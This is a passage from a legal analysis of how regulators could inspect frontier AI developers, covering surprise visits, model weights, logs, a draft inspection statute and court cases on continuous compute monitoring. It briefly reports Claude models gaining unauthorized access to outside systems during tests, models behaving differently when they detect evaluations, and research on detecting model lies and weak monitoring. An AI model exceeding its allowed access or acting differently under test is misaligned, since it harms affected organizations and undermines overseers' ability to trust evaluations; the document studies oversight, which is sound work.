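Inspectors who only want to count chips could announce their visit weeks ahead, because chips are hard to hide in large numbers. A developer that keeps 100,000 chips in servers of eight would have 12,500 servers to move, along with their cables and cooling equipment. Staff could truck some of them away before the visit, but that would leave empty racks, and the chip supplier would still have its sales records.

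It is much easier to change what the chips are doing. An operator could pause a training run and start a harmless job before inspectors reached the building. But the company could not fit the whole run into the time between visits. The state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. If each of the 100,000 chips delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the time needed is:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

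In a 12-hour night, those chips would do less than 2 percent of the work. But a company with a million of them would finish in about three days, so a fixed threshold will give inspectors less time to catch a run in progress as data centers grow.

Either run would leave evidence outside the company. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, including its cooling, the training would use roughly 70 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which the electricity supplier would have on record. If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company would also have billing records. Inspectors could tell from these records that a very large computation took place, but not whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. For that, they would need the developer's logs or some form of remote monitoring.

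A secret data center would be a better reason for surprise, because its owner could shut it down before an announced visit. But inspectors can't visit a site until they know where it is. Once they have evidence of an undeclared data center, they should have little difficulty getting a warrant.

### Model weights

Weights are much easier to move. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second link would transfer them in about 27 minutes, and a link ten times as fast would take less than three minutes.

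A developer would rarely gain much by moving its main model. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, and deleting every copy would destroy the product of an expensive training run. A company that uses a model every day also can't hide it for long without disrupting its own work.

Developers would be more tempted to give inspectors the wrong model, perhaps an earlier version that did better on safety tests. Officials could guard against this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer recorded the model's fingerprint when it finished training, inspectors could make an appointment months later and check the weights against it. The check would not help if the developer had recorded the fingerprint of the wrong file.

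Surprise would matter more if inspectors were looking for an unauthorized copy on a poorly protected machine, which staff could delete as soon as they heard about the visit. Network traffic records might show that somebody had made the copy, but only if the company kept them and nobody had edited them. Even a surprise visit might be too slow, because staff could easily delete the copy while inspectors got through the building's security, which ought to be strict, and found the right machine.

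### Training logs and safety test results

An employee can change one entry in a training log in seconds, but falsifying the history of a whole training run is much harder because the run leaves traces in the job scheduler, the stored versions of the model, the staff's messages and any cloud bills. Inspectors could also check the figures against each other. If a log showed half the legal threshold but 100,000 chips had been busy for 29 days, the developer would have to explain what else the chips were doing.

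Developers could cite the FBI agents in the Third Circuit's case, who doubted that a producer could forge records within a day. The government could reply that a frontier developer has far better tools for forgery, since its models can write large amounts of plausible text and code. That weakens the comparison, but a developer would still struggle to change records held by its suppliers, and employees who knew about the forgery could report it.

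Deleting records is easier than forging them, and an inspector who finds a gap in the logs may not be able to tell what is missing. This is a good reason to require developers to keep their logs and to copy important records early. It is a weaker reason for surprise inspections, because a company could delete incriminating logs long before any inspector came.

The number of records is also a problem for inspectors, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a task. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, staff found a set the scan had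 missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious. A person who spent one second on each flagged transcript would need more than 100 days without a break. Preparing records for an outsider revealed the fourth incident, which inspectors visiting for an afternoon would have had very little chance of finding.

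However, Anthropic was looking for incidents and wanted to disclose them. A company that wanted to conceal one could leave it out of the records it prepared. The episode is good evidence that planned access can uncover honest mistakes, but it doesn't show that it would detect deliberate concealment.

Safety test results are easier to check than most records because inspectors can often repeat the test. If a developer falsifies a score but keeps the model, a new test may expose it. Inspectors would need time to prepare the test and enough computing power to run it, so a scheduled visit would suit them better than an unannounced one.

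One weakness of repeating a test is that a model may behave differently when it detects one. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its assessment that this may happen more often than the company believes. Surprising the staff would not solve this, because the model could still recognize the test from its content.

### Security controls

The government's argument for surprise is strongest when it wants to see how a company protects its systems on an ordinary day. Employees might share passwords, leave a secure door open or have access to model weights they don't need. Managers who expected a visit could correct all of this in an afternoon and let the problems return afterward. The operator of the Scotia mine did much the same with its ventilation before the 1976 disaster.

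Some of these changes would leave a trace. A computer system can record that an administrator removed someone's access on Monday and restored it on Wednesday. But a company with weak security may not keep such records reliably, and an open door usually leaves no record.

Developers could reply that a company can only fix or hide problems it knows about. In all four incidents that Anthropic described, an outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Warning of an inspection might have led staff to find and fix the error, which would have been a good result. Notice does more harm when a company knows about a weakness and fixes it only until the inspectors leave.

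### Can officials guard digital evidence?

In *Patel*, the Supreme Court answered the city's argument about surprise by saying that police could get an ex parte warrant or guard the hotel register until a hearing. For digital evidence, officials might add a preservation order, which requires a company to keep particular records while a court decides who may see them.

Guarding digital records is much harder than guarding a book. An officer can stand beside a computer in San Francisco while an engineer in another city deletes the files on it. To prevent this, officials would have to copy the files or block the staff's access, which could stop the company from working. Copying is reasonable for a limited set of logs. Two terabytes of logs would take 27 minutes, the same as the weights over the same link. Copying the weights is a worse solution because of the risk of theft.

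A preservation order would stop a company from routinely deleting old files and make it hard for anyone to claim later that they destroyed evidence by accident. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. But the order would also warn the company, and a dishonest employee could delete the files before officials saw them. The order would be more reliable if officials sent it to a cloud company or electricity supplier that had no reason to protect the developer. It could not preserve physical conditions, such as an open door.

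Ex parte warrants work as well for digital evidence as for paper. The company doesn't know that inspectors are applying for one, so the application gives it no chance to delete anything. Staff could start deleting files once inspectors arrive, but that risk is the same with or without a warrant. If inspectors saw someone deleting files, they could probably intervene under the emergency exception.

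The government would also struggle to argue that it had too many inspections to get a warrant for each. That argument was a serious one for mines and for the hotels in Los Angeles, but there are few frontier developers. If officials visited ten companies once a month, they would need 120 warrants a year. Even if each company had 20 sites and officials visited every site monthly, they would need only 2,400.

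Scalia replied in *Patel* that alternatives always exist, so no inspection program could meet the necessity criterion if the availability of a warrant were enough to defeat it. A judge who followed *Burger* might accept Congress's view that developers would hide violations and not ask whether warrants would work equally well.

The government could also argue, citing *Biswell*, that a warrant flexible enough to allow frequent surprise visits protects the owner very little. This argument has some force for AI, since a judge would probably approve almost any routine visit to a licensed developer. But a warrant could protect an AI developer more than it would a gun dealer. Even a judge who never refused an application could limit which files inspectors opened, stop them from copying weights and protect users' conversations with a chatbot.

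A court that followed *Patel*'s reasoning would probably find that some inspections of AI developers needed to be a surprise, but that the government could preserve the surprise with warrants. A court that followed *Burger* more closely might uphold warrantless visits to check security controls. Either court would have more reason to doubt a claim that inspectors needed immediate access to every record.

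### What a short visit could learn

The case for surprise also depends on inspectors recognizing a violation when they see it. An inspector could spot a refilled liquor bottle or check the number on a car part within minutes, but the most important questions about a frontier model take much longer to answer.

METR recently spent 11 weeks trying to answer such a question. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team studied internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

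More access would have helped. Lorica notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. But much of the uncertainty came from the evidence itself, which a surprise visit would not have made clearer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of what the evaluators saw had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

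METR has also found weaknesses in a developer's safeguards just by reading documents. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Their best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards.

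The reviewers relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their work as "relatively lightweight." Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version persuaded them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They needed confidential access to learn this, but not a surprise inspection. This worked because Anthropic had written the examples down and agreed to share them, which a less cooperative company might not do.

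Other reviews had similar results. METR (2026) used nonpublic material to examine the argument in Anthropic's February report about the risk of AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Scheduled reviews can also cover several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part during the same month in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents inside these companies.

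Experiments help explain why preparation matters so much. Goyal and colleagues trained small detection programs to do an auditor's job. A program that saw only a model's final answers scored about 0.5 at detecting substituted answers, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. More data or computing power did not improve the score.

Programs that detect lies by language models scored 0.92 on average with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no such access. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the score rose to 0.98. But programs with the most data and access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies that had not been in their training. Extra data and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals when measuring whether a model treated two groups differently.

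An inspector would therefore have to decide what to test, choose the right kind of access and build the tools before the visit. The government could do all of this without announcing the inspection, but the company would also have to connect the tools to its systems and supply computing power, which is difficult without some notice.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody has settled how to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardized safety claims that an outsider could verify. Brundage and colleagues think audits that could rule out serious deception by a company are not yet feasible. A surprise inspection might catch a careless lie, but inspectors would still lack the methods to measure this risk or rule out serious deception.

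Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend regular deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated checks of the parts that change fastest. These recommendations support frequent access, which the mining law also provided, but officials could schedule most of those reviews.

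Some evaluators may soon have ongoing access to AI developers instead of making scheduled or surprise visits. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. People who work inside a company for months see its ordinary habits, which staff can't hide every day. Such access could reveal poor security almost as well as a surprise visit would, while leaving time for difficult tests. It depends on the company's consent, however, and a government that required it would have to justify it under the Fourth Amendment.

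### Where notice would do harm

The table compares how quickly a developer could change each kind of evidence with what inspectors could still find afterward.

| What inspectors want to see | How fast a company could change it | What would remain | Does the inspection need surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Weeks to move a large site; minutes to change the work | Sales records, electricity use and cloud bills | No for counting chips; sometimes for seeing current work |
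| Training logs | Seconds to change an entry; much longer to forge a full history | Matching records elsewhere, or suspicious gaps | Usually not, if officials copy key records early |
| Model weights | Under half an hour to copy; less to delete | A fingerprint, and perhaps network records | No for a known model; yes for an unauthorized copy |
| Safety test results | Seconds to change a score | The model, on which inspectors can repeat the test | No |
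| Security controls | Minutes to a few hours | Access records, if the company keeps them | Yes, for checking ordinary practice |

If notice would do no harm, the government could use a subpoena or a scheduled visit with precompliance review, and would not need the closely regulated industry exception. A law that allowed warrantless entry only to check security controls and look for unauthorized copies of weights would be much more likely to meet the necessity criterion than one that let inspectors examine all of a developer's records on the spot.

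## What an inspection statute for AI developers would have to say

The third *Burger* criterion requires the statute to set limits on warrantless inspections, because no judge has set them. Congress would have to decide who may inspect AI developers, at which sites, at what hours, how often, and what they may look at. Lawmakers and agencies have settled these points in very different ways for nuclear plants, dangerous pathogens, guns and chemicals, and some of their clauses would be risky to copy.

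### What a warrant would tell the owner

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit chemical plants in member countries. If an American plant refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the warrant to specify, among other things, the purpose of the visit, the items, documents and areas to search, the earliest start and latest finish, and how the treaty's inspectors chose the site. The warrant must also name the inspectors if the government knows who they are.

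Years before any visit, Congress can define the business, list the rooms and records open to inspection, set the hours and say which officials may come. It is harder to explain in advance why inspectors will choose a particular site on a particular day, which was one of the problems with the Los Angeles hotel ordinance in *Patel*. The best solution is to take that choice away from inspectors, either by requiring a set number of visits to every site, as the mining law does, or by selecting sites at random.

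The U.S. Supreme Court applied these limits fairly loosely in *Burger*, where it asked whether the statute "as a whole" restrained inspectors. It also noted that the gun law it had upheld allowed inspections "at all reasonable times." After *Patel*, lawmakers would be unwise to rely on wording that vague.

### Four existing inspection laws

| Business | Legal basis | Notice of a routine visit | Number of routine visits | If the owner refuses |
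|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | Atomic Energy Act and regulations | None; some inspectors work on site | Continuous presence | The plant breaks the rules of its license |
| Pathogen laboratories | Bioterrorism law of 2002 and regulations | None | No stated limit | The laboratory can lose its registration |
| Gun dealers | Gun Control Act, as amended in 1986 | None required | At most one record check in 12 months | The dealer can lose the license after a hearing |
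| Chemical plants | 1998 act carrying out the treaty | Written notice | For most plants, no warrant after two visits in a year | The government applies for a warrant |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at power plants. Its regulation gives them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees," once they have identified themselves and followed the site's access controls. The NRC reworded the clause to stress the comparison with employees, as commenters on the proposal had recommended, according to an explanatory paper from the commission. The comparison also limits inspectors, who must go through the same security checks as the staff. On request, a plant must also give them a rent-free private office with heating, lighting and cleaning, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

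Stationing inspectors at every plant all year largely solves the problem of singling out one business. This arrangement would be more intrusive at an AI developer, where a resident inspector with an employee's access could see unpublished research and users' conversations every day.

Laboratories need federal registration to hold "select agents," which are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health. The 2002 law gives officials general authority to inspect these laboratories, and the Code of Federal Regulations adds that laboratories must admit inspectors "without prior notification" and let them copy any records related to the regulated work. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2019 Responsible Official Workshop Inspections* (2019) goes further, stating that inspectors can enter "at any time without any preconditions." A laboratory that refuses can lose its registration,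 and anyone who knowingly keeps a select agent without registration faces up to five years in prison.

This clause would be a poor model for AI because it sets no hours, no number of visits and no method of choosing laboratories. The accompanying record-keeping rules are a much better model. A laboratory must record who took a pathogen out of storage, when they took and returned it, and everyone who entered the area. A developer could keep almost the same log for each copy of its model weights. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections* also turns the rules into yes-or-no questions, so laboratories can see what inspectors will check.

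Gun dealers now have more protection than the Supreme Court required in *Biswell*. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* normally requires federal agents to get a warrant based on reasonable cause to believe that a dealer has broken the law. Without a warrant, they can check a dealer's compliance with the record-keeping rules only once in 12 months, though they can also inspect to trace a particular gun or investigate someone other than the dealer. *Right of entry and examination*, a rule of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces these requirements, limits inspections to business hours and lets officers seize only records that are material evidence of a violation.

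In practice, the annual limit rarely matters. The Justice Department's inspector general found 2,275 active licensees who had gone more than a decade without an inspection. A law that sets a maximum number of inspections but no minimum can leave owners with little reason to expect any, although regular inspections are part of what makes a statute an adequate substitute for a warrant. Because there are so few frontier developers, an agency could realistically promise a minimum.

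The chemical weapons law relies least on surprise. The U.S. Code requires written notice to the plant, normally within six hours of the government learning of a routine inspection. An FBI agent accompanies the international team, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, which makes it harder for those agencies to use the visit for their own inspections. The owner can refuse consent "for any reason or no reason." The government can then seek a warrant without the owner taking part, and the judge must issue it promptly if the application meets the statute's requirements. If another country requests a special inspection because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

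AI developers could argue that if chemical weapons inspectors can work with warrants, inspectors of AI models can too. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about workload and judicial delay. It is a weaker answer to the concern that seeking a warrant would remove the element of surprise, because the treaty's routine inspections mainly check a plant against its declarations, and the plant gets notice anyway.

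Of the four clauses, the Supreme Court has ruled only on the one for gun dealers, in the broader version in force in 1972. Its remark about nuclear power in the mining case did not concern an actual inspection rule. The chemical weapons law provides for warrants, so the question of whether warrantless inspection is constitutional largely does not arise.

### A draft law for AI developers

Suppose Congress already licensed frontier developers and had set detailed safety rules for them. An inspection law could then contain these clauses:

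- Coverage: The law applies to companies licensed to train general-purpose AI models with more than 10^26 operations, and only at the sites named in their licenses. A license cannot name anyone's home. In a shared data center, inspectors may examine only the space and machines the developer uses.
- Timing: Inspectors visit each site twice a year without notice, during business hours, on dates chosen at random. Any further visit needs consent or a warrant.
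- Scope: Inspectors may examine the locks, cameras and access controls that protect model weights, the list of people with access, the logs of who used it, and the register of stored copies. They may also check the machines on which the developer stores or runs its models for unregistered copies. They may examine nothing else.
- Other records: The agency must use an administrative subpoena to get training logs and safety test results.
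- Inspectors: Only civil employees of the licensing agency may inspect. They must have training in computer security and a security clearance, and they have no power to arrest. They show identification and hand over a copy of the law when they arrive.
- Confidentiality: Inspectors may not copy or remove model weights, and the agency must protect any trade secrets it learns.
- Refusal: If a company refuses entry, the agency may ask a federal judge for an order. The company must leave the listed systems and records unaltered until the judge decides. It faces no penalty for refusing unless it disobeys the order.

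### Testing the draft

The substantial interest criterion should be easy to meet, since theft of a dangerous model could harm people far beyond the company that lost it.

Necessity is harder to show. The scope clause helps by limiting unannounced visits to security controls and unauthorized copies of weights, where a warning would do the most harm. But with ten companies and 20 sites each, inspectors would need only 400 warrants a year, so a judge who followed *Patel* closely might still require warrants.

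The draft does better as a substitute for a warrant. A developer would know from its license which sites inspectors can visit, and from the statute what they can see. Inspectors could not single out a company they disliked, because every site would get the same number of visits. Capping the number of visits would also answer Scalia's objection in *Patel* that a minimum number does not stop inspectors from coming ten times a day.

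The statute would need to define "business hours," because data centers run all night and inspectors who came only by day would never see what the night shift did. One of the old liquor statutes let officials enter at night if the building was open. An AI law could similarly allow visits whenever a site had its normal staff on duty.

Two visits a year would find lasting problems much more reliably than brief ones. Suppose a site has 250 working days a year and leaves a security weakness open for 20 of them. If inspectors choose their two dates independently, the chance that at least one falls in that period is:

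1 − (1 − 20/250)² = 1 − 0.92² = about 0.15, or 15 percent

A fixed number of visits has another drawback. If both happen by June, the company knows it will have no more routine visits until January. The gun law has the same weakness, because a dealer who has just had a routine record check can expect a year without another.

Congress could fix this with a monthly lottery that gave each site a one-in-six chance of a visit. Sites would still average two visits a year, but companies could never be sure that inspectors had finished. About 11 percent of sites would get no visit in a given year, so the law should also guarantee each site at least one a year. A lottery should satisfy the concern in *Patel* about discretion, since inspectors would choose neither the site nor the date. The chemical weapons law already requires random selection for some plants.

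The refusal clause gives developers the precompliance review that was missing in *Patel*. The U.S. Supreme Court noted there that many states let officers apply for warrants by telephone, so the wait might last only hours. A developer's staff could still lock an open door or delete a file in that time. The duty to leave things unaltered would make that illegal, but the agency could not always prove it had happened. If the agency expected a refusal, it should get an ex parte warrant before the visit.

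With this refusal clause, the law would barely need the closely regulated industry exception. A company that let inspectors in, knowing it could refuse without penalty, would probably have consented. If it refused, a judge would decide whether they could enter. The law could therefore be upheld even if a court held that frontier AI development was not closely regulated. But an uncooperative company would get some warning before an inspection.

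### Changing one clause at a time

The draft's limits on inspectors substitute for a warrant, and its refusal clause lets a company object before facing a penalty. Both protect the draft against a legal challenge. The table shows how each change would affect these protections.

| Change to the draft | Do the limits still do the work of a warrant? | Can the company object before a penalty? | Likely result |
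|---|---|---|---|
| Police carry out inspections | Yes | Yes | The law survives |
| No limit on the number of visits | Yes, if every site still gets a minimum; probably not if inspectors choose freely | Yes | Free choice makes inspectors depend on consent or a judge |
| Inspectors can examine "any relevant system" | No | Yes | A court strikes out or narrows the phrase |
| Refusing entry can lead to jail | Yes | No | The law survives only if the industry is closely regulated |

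Using police would do the least legal damage, because *Burger* allowed it. But the Court in *Patel* said that warrantless searches of this kind need a main purpose other than general crime control, so Congress would have to show that officers were checking compliance with the license, not looking for crimes. Police would also be a poor practical choice, since few officers could tell whether someone had edited an access log.

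Removing the limit on visits would matter less if inspectors still had to visit every site at least twice. The mining law also sets a minimum number of visits but no maximum. If Congress dropped the minimum too, inspectors could visit one developer every week and ignore its rivals, much as police could with hotels. A company could still refuse entry, and a judge would then want to know why the agency had chosen it. OSHA lost in *Barlow's* partly because it could not give a good reason for choosing that company.

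Allowing inspectors to see "any relevant system" would be the worst drafting mistake. The Ninth Circuit struck down the similarly open-ended phrase "any law" in *Vondra*, the Montana massage case. A vague limit is also more dangerous in an office network than in a junkyard, because an inspector who started with an access log could move on to email, research code and users' conversations from the same desk and call all of them relevant.

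The government would point out that pathogen inspectors can examine "any records relating to" regulated activities, but the same regulations describe in detail those activities and the records a laboratory must keep. If Congress wanted a flexible phrase, it could refer to systems that a developer must maintain under its license, so the company could at least work out what the phrase covered. A court that struck "any relevant system" would probably leave the other clauses in force, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Vondra*.

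The threat of jail for refusing an inspection would have the most uncertain effect, because the whole law would then depend on whether courts classified frontier AI development, a new industry, as closely regulated. If they did, criminal penalties alone should not make the law invalid, since the Supreme Court upheld inspections under New York's junkyard law, which made refusal a misdemeanor. Otherwise, *Patel* would almost certainly rule out those penalties.

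Combining the changes would be riskier than making any one of them. The Los Angeles hotel ordinance and New York's junkyard law both used police inspectors, set no schedule for inspections and made refusal a crime. The Supreme Court upheld only the junkyard law, mainly because it considered junkyards closely regulated. Congress should not assume that the Court would see AI developers the same way.

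Congress could punish companies less harshly for refusing an inspection by putting their licenses at risk. Under the gun law, a dealer who is about to lose a license can ask for a hearing, and the government must delay the revocation until the hearing is over. The dealer can then ask a federal court to review the case afresh. A similar process would give AI developers a reason to cooperate and let them object before losing their licenses. The person running the hearing would have to be neutral.

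### Protecting weights and trade secrets

Every inspector with access to a developer's systems is another person whom a thief could bribe, hack or impersonate. *Certified Safe* warns of "massive potential rewards for model theft" and recommends that a regulator have its own information and personnel security in place before it starts approving models. The agency's inspection reports would need protection too, because a list of a developer's security weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker.

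The most effective precaution is to keep inspectors away from the weights. Inspectors checking security need to know where the copies are and who can reach them, but they do not need to open the files. To confirm which model is on a machine, they could watch an employee calculate the model's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code, and take only that code with them. A dishonest company might rig its machine to display the expected code, but the agency could reduce that risk by using a checking device that both sides had examined and that never left the site.

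Inspectors should also leave their phones and storage drives at the door, since a pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes. Working in pairs would make it harder for one corrupt inspector to copy anything unnoticed.

Surprise visits make impersonation easier because the company is not expecting anyone. Select agent inspectors show government identification, and where a laboratory requires it, the Federal Select Agent Program confirms their clearances before the inspection begins. If that confirmation arrives shortly before the visit, it may alert the laboratory. The NRC rule suggests a better method. It covers resident inspectors and others whom the regional administrator has identified as likely to inspect the plant. An AI agency could likewise send each developer a list of approved inspectors every year, so the company could verify their identities without learning when they would come.

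The law itself should impose the duty of confidentiality, because inspectors may be unable to promise it to a company. Select agent inspectors, for example, cannot sign a laboratory's confidentiality agreement and instead follow the program's own policy. The chemical weapons law gives companies firmer protection. Its provision in the U.S. Code, *Confidentiality of information*, exempts their confidential business information from public records requests, with some exceptions. *Confidential Business Information*, a set of rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines the term to include research data, chemical structures and plant designs. An AI law could use a similar list covering weights, training code and the designs of unreleased models.

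Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of confidential business information* (2024), a chemical plant must identify its confidential information so that officials can mark it. Officials who use that information in a new document must mark that document too. A similar rule would help an AI agency keep track of sensitive details as they passed from an inspector's notes into reports.

The chemical weapons law also limits what inspectors can remove from a site. They can take samples, but the owner decides who collects them, and no sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States. An AI law should be stricter and require inspectors to run any tests on the company's premises. A chemical sample only shows what a plant makes, but anyone who obtains a full copy of a model's weights has the model itself.

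Inspectors who found an unauthorized copy of the weights would have to preserve the evidence without creating another copy. They could disconnect the machine from the network, seal it and ask a judge for a warrant to search it. This would resemble guarding the hotel register in *Patel*, although the machine would be easier to guard once it was offline.

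## Continuous electronic monitoring of compute

Two surprise visits a year would show inspectors very little of what happens in a data center, whereas an electronic monitor could report on its chips around the clock. Regulators already require similar devices in a few trades, so courts have had to decide whether the closely regulated industry exception, which developed around visits by inspectors, also lets the government collect data continuously. The main cases concern lobster boats, charter boats, chauffeured cars and gun shops.

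The electronic logs that New York's highest court upheld for truckers were a fairly easy early example because they avoided collecting unnecessary information about drivers (Insurance Journal, 2023). The newer cases involve more data, some of it about people not involved in running the business.

### How compute monitoring would work

One proposal is for cloud companies to report customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. Lu and *Governing Through the Cloud* both consider this idea, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers. Their billing records already show how many chips each customer uses, and for how long. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips running for a week would perform:

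10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 604,800 seconds = about 2.4 × 10^24 operations

That is about 2 percent of the 10^26 threshold in the state laws, so a regulator could rule out most customers from billing records, without knowing anything about their work. A customer might try to avoid a report by using several accounts or cloud companies, so the reports would have to identify who was really renting the chips.

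Developers that own their chips have no cloud company to report on them. They could instead log when the chips were in use and how many were working together. A more detailed log could include cryptographic fingerprints of the model taken at intervals during training, which would help inspectors match a finished model to the run that produced it.

Chips can also help show where they are. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem nearer. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. The bill is about smuggling,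 but an AI regulator could use the same method to check that a developer's chips were roughly where the developer said they were.

These methods differ widely in how much they reveal about a developer's work. A location check reveals almost nothing, while a rival could learn from a usage log when the company was training its next model. A monitor that copied everything the chips processed would collect model weights, training data and users' conversations, none of which officials need to measure compute.

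### Trackers on lobster boats

Maine requires lobster fishermen with federal permits to carry a GPS tracker that reports the boat's position every minute while it is moving. The tracker stays on at the dock and during personal trips. The requirement is meant mainly to protect right whales from fishing lines, but also to give officials better data on the lobster fishery. In *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held that the requirement did not violate the Fourth Amendment.

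Maine conceded that the tracking was a search, and the fishermen conceded that lobster fishing was closely regulated and that Maine had a substantial interest in regulating it. Frank Thompson, the fisherman who appealed, tried to withdraw the concession about close regulation, but the court would not let him. The decision is therefore good authority on how the *Burger* criteria apply to constant tracking, but not on which industries qualify for the exception.

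Thompson argued that constant tracking was unnecessary because Maine could limit tracking to federal waters or record boats' positions less often. The court answered that, under the necessity criterion, the government must need to search without a warrant, but its method only has to reasonably serve its interest. Thompson also wanted the court to decide separately whether constant tracking was reasonable, but the court considered the *Burger* criteria a complete test of reasonableness.

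The court had a practical reason for its approach, since judges can't easily say how often a tracker must report to protect whales. But the approach removes an important limit. If an AI regulator showed that it needed to collect some chip data without a warrant, the necessity criterion would hardly affect whether it collected a monthly total or a reading every second.

Any limit would then have to come from the requirement that the rules substitute for a warrant. The First Circuit thought it helped that the trackers apply to every boat alike, so no official can use them to single out one owner, but saw a disadvantage in that the search is continuous while a boat is in the water. The court accepted the continuous search because fishermen can haul traps at almost any hour and because the trackers report only time and position.

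Data centers also run day and night, so a court that followed this reasoning would probably not object to constant monitoring in itself. It would have more reason to object to the data collected. A device that reported only a chip's location or total operations would resemble the lobster tracker, but one that reported the contents of the chip's memory would not.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's case on October 5, 2026. That left the decision in place but does not mean the justices agreed with it.

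### What the charter-boat ruling decided

In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023), the Fifth Circuit set aside a federal rule that required charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico to report their position at least once an hour, even when the captain was using them for personal trips. The equipment cost $3,000, plus $40 to $75 a month, and the businesses that had to buy it had a net income of about $26,000 a year.

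The court held that the fisheries statute did not authorize the trackers, and that the agency had neither answered the public's privacy objections nor justified the costs. It wrote that the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment," but expressly left that question undecided. It also held that charter fishing was not closely regulated, which supported its narrow reading of the statute, though only two of the three judges joined that part.

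The Gulf charter boat rule failed in court and Maine's lobster boat rule survived, even though the charter boats' trackers reported far less often. The Gulf captains disputed that their industry was closely regulated, while the lobster fishermen had conceded that theirs was. The captains could also challenge the agency under the fisheries statute and federal rules on how agencies make decisions. The different outcomes therefore don't show that one court accepts constant tracking and the other forbids it.

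The decision is most useful for compute monitoring in what it says about statutory authority. The agency relied on its power to require "equipment" on boats, but the court found that the trackers did not help enforce anything in the statute. Similarly, an AI regulator with a general power to collect reports should not assume that it can order companies to install monitors. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements, but it might lack the authority to put trackers on chips.

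The captains also had to report every trip already, and the government's lawyer could not name one false report. An AI regulator that already received billing records from cloud companies would need to explain what constant monitoring would add. It might argue that monitoring, unlike monthly bills, could reveal a large training run while officials could still stop it.

### From keeping trip records to sending them

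New York City's rules for hired cars show how a duty to keep records can grow. According to Wheely's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026), in 1997 the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission required companies to keep records of each pickup for six months, which officials could inspect during business hours. In 2014 it required companies to send it the records regularly, and in 2017 it added the time and place of every drop-off to help identify drivers who worked too long.

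Companies now send this information every month. They can give an address, an intersection, or coordinates precise to about three feet. The records don't include passengers' names, but a trip that starts at someone's home may be enough to identify them. A missing or inaccurate report can lead to a fine of $100 to $500 and suspension of the company's license.

Wheely, which runs an app for booking chauffeured cars, sued in February 2026, shortly before it began operating in the city. On April 10, Judge Colleen McMahon upheld the rules. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that she also rejected claims based on the First Amendment and the federal Stored Communications Act.

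According to Wheely's brief, McMahon accepted that the company had an interest in keeping its trip data confidential. But she ruled that the industry was closely regulated and that the rules met the *Burger* criteria. She added that the rules would be lawful even outside the exception, because a company could bring a challenge in state court under a procedure called Article 78.

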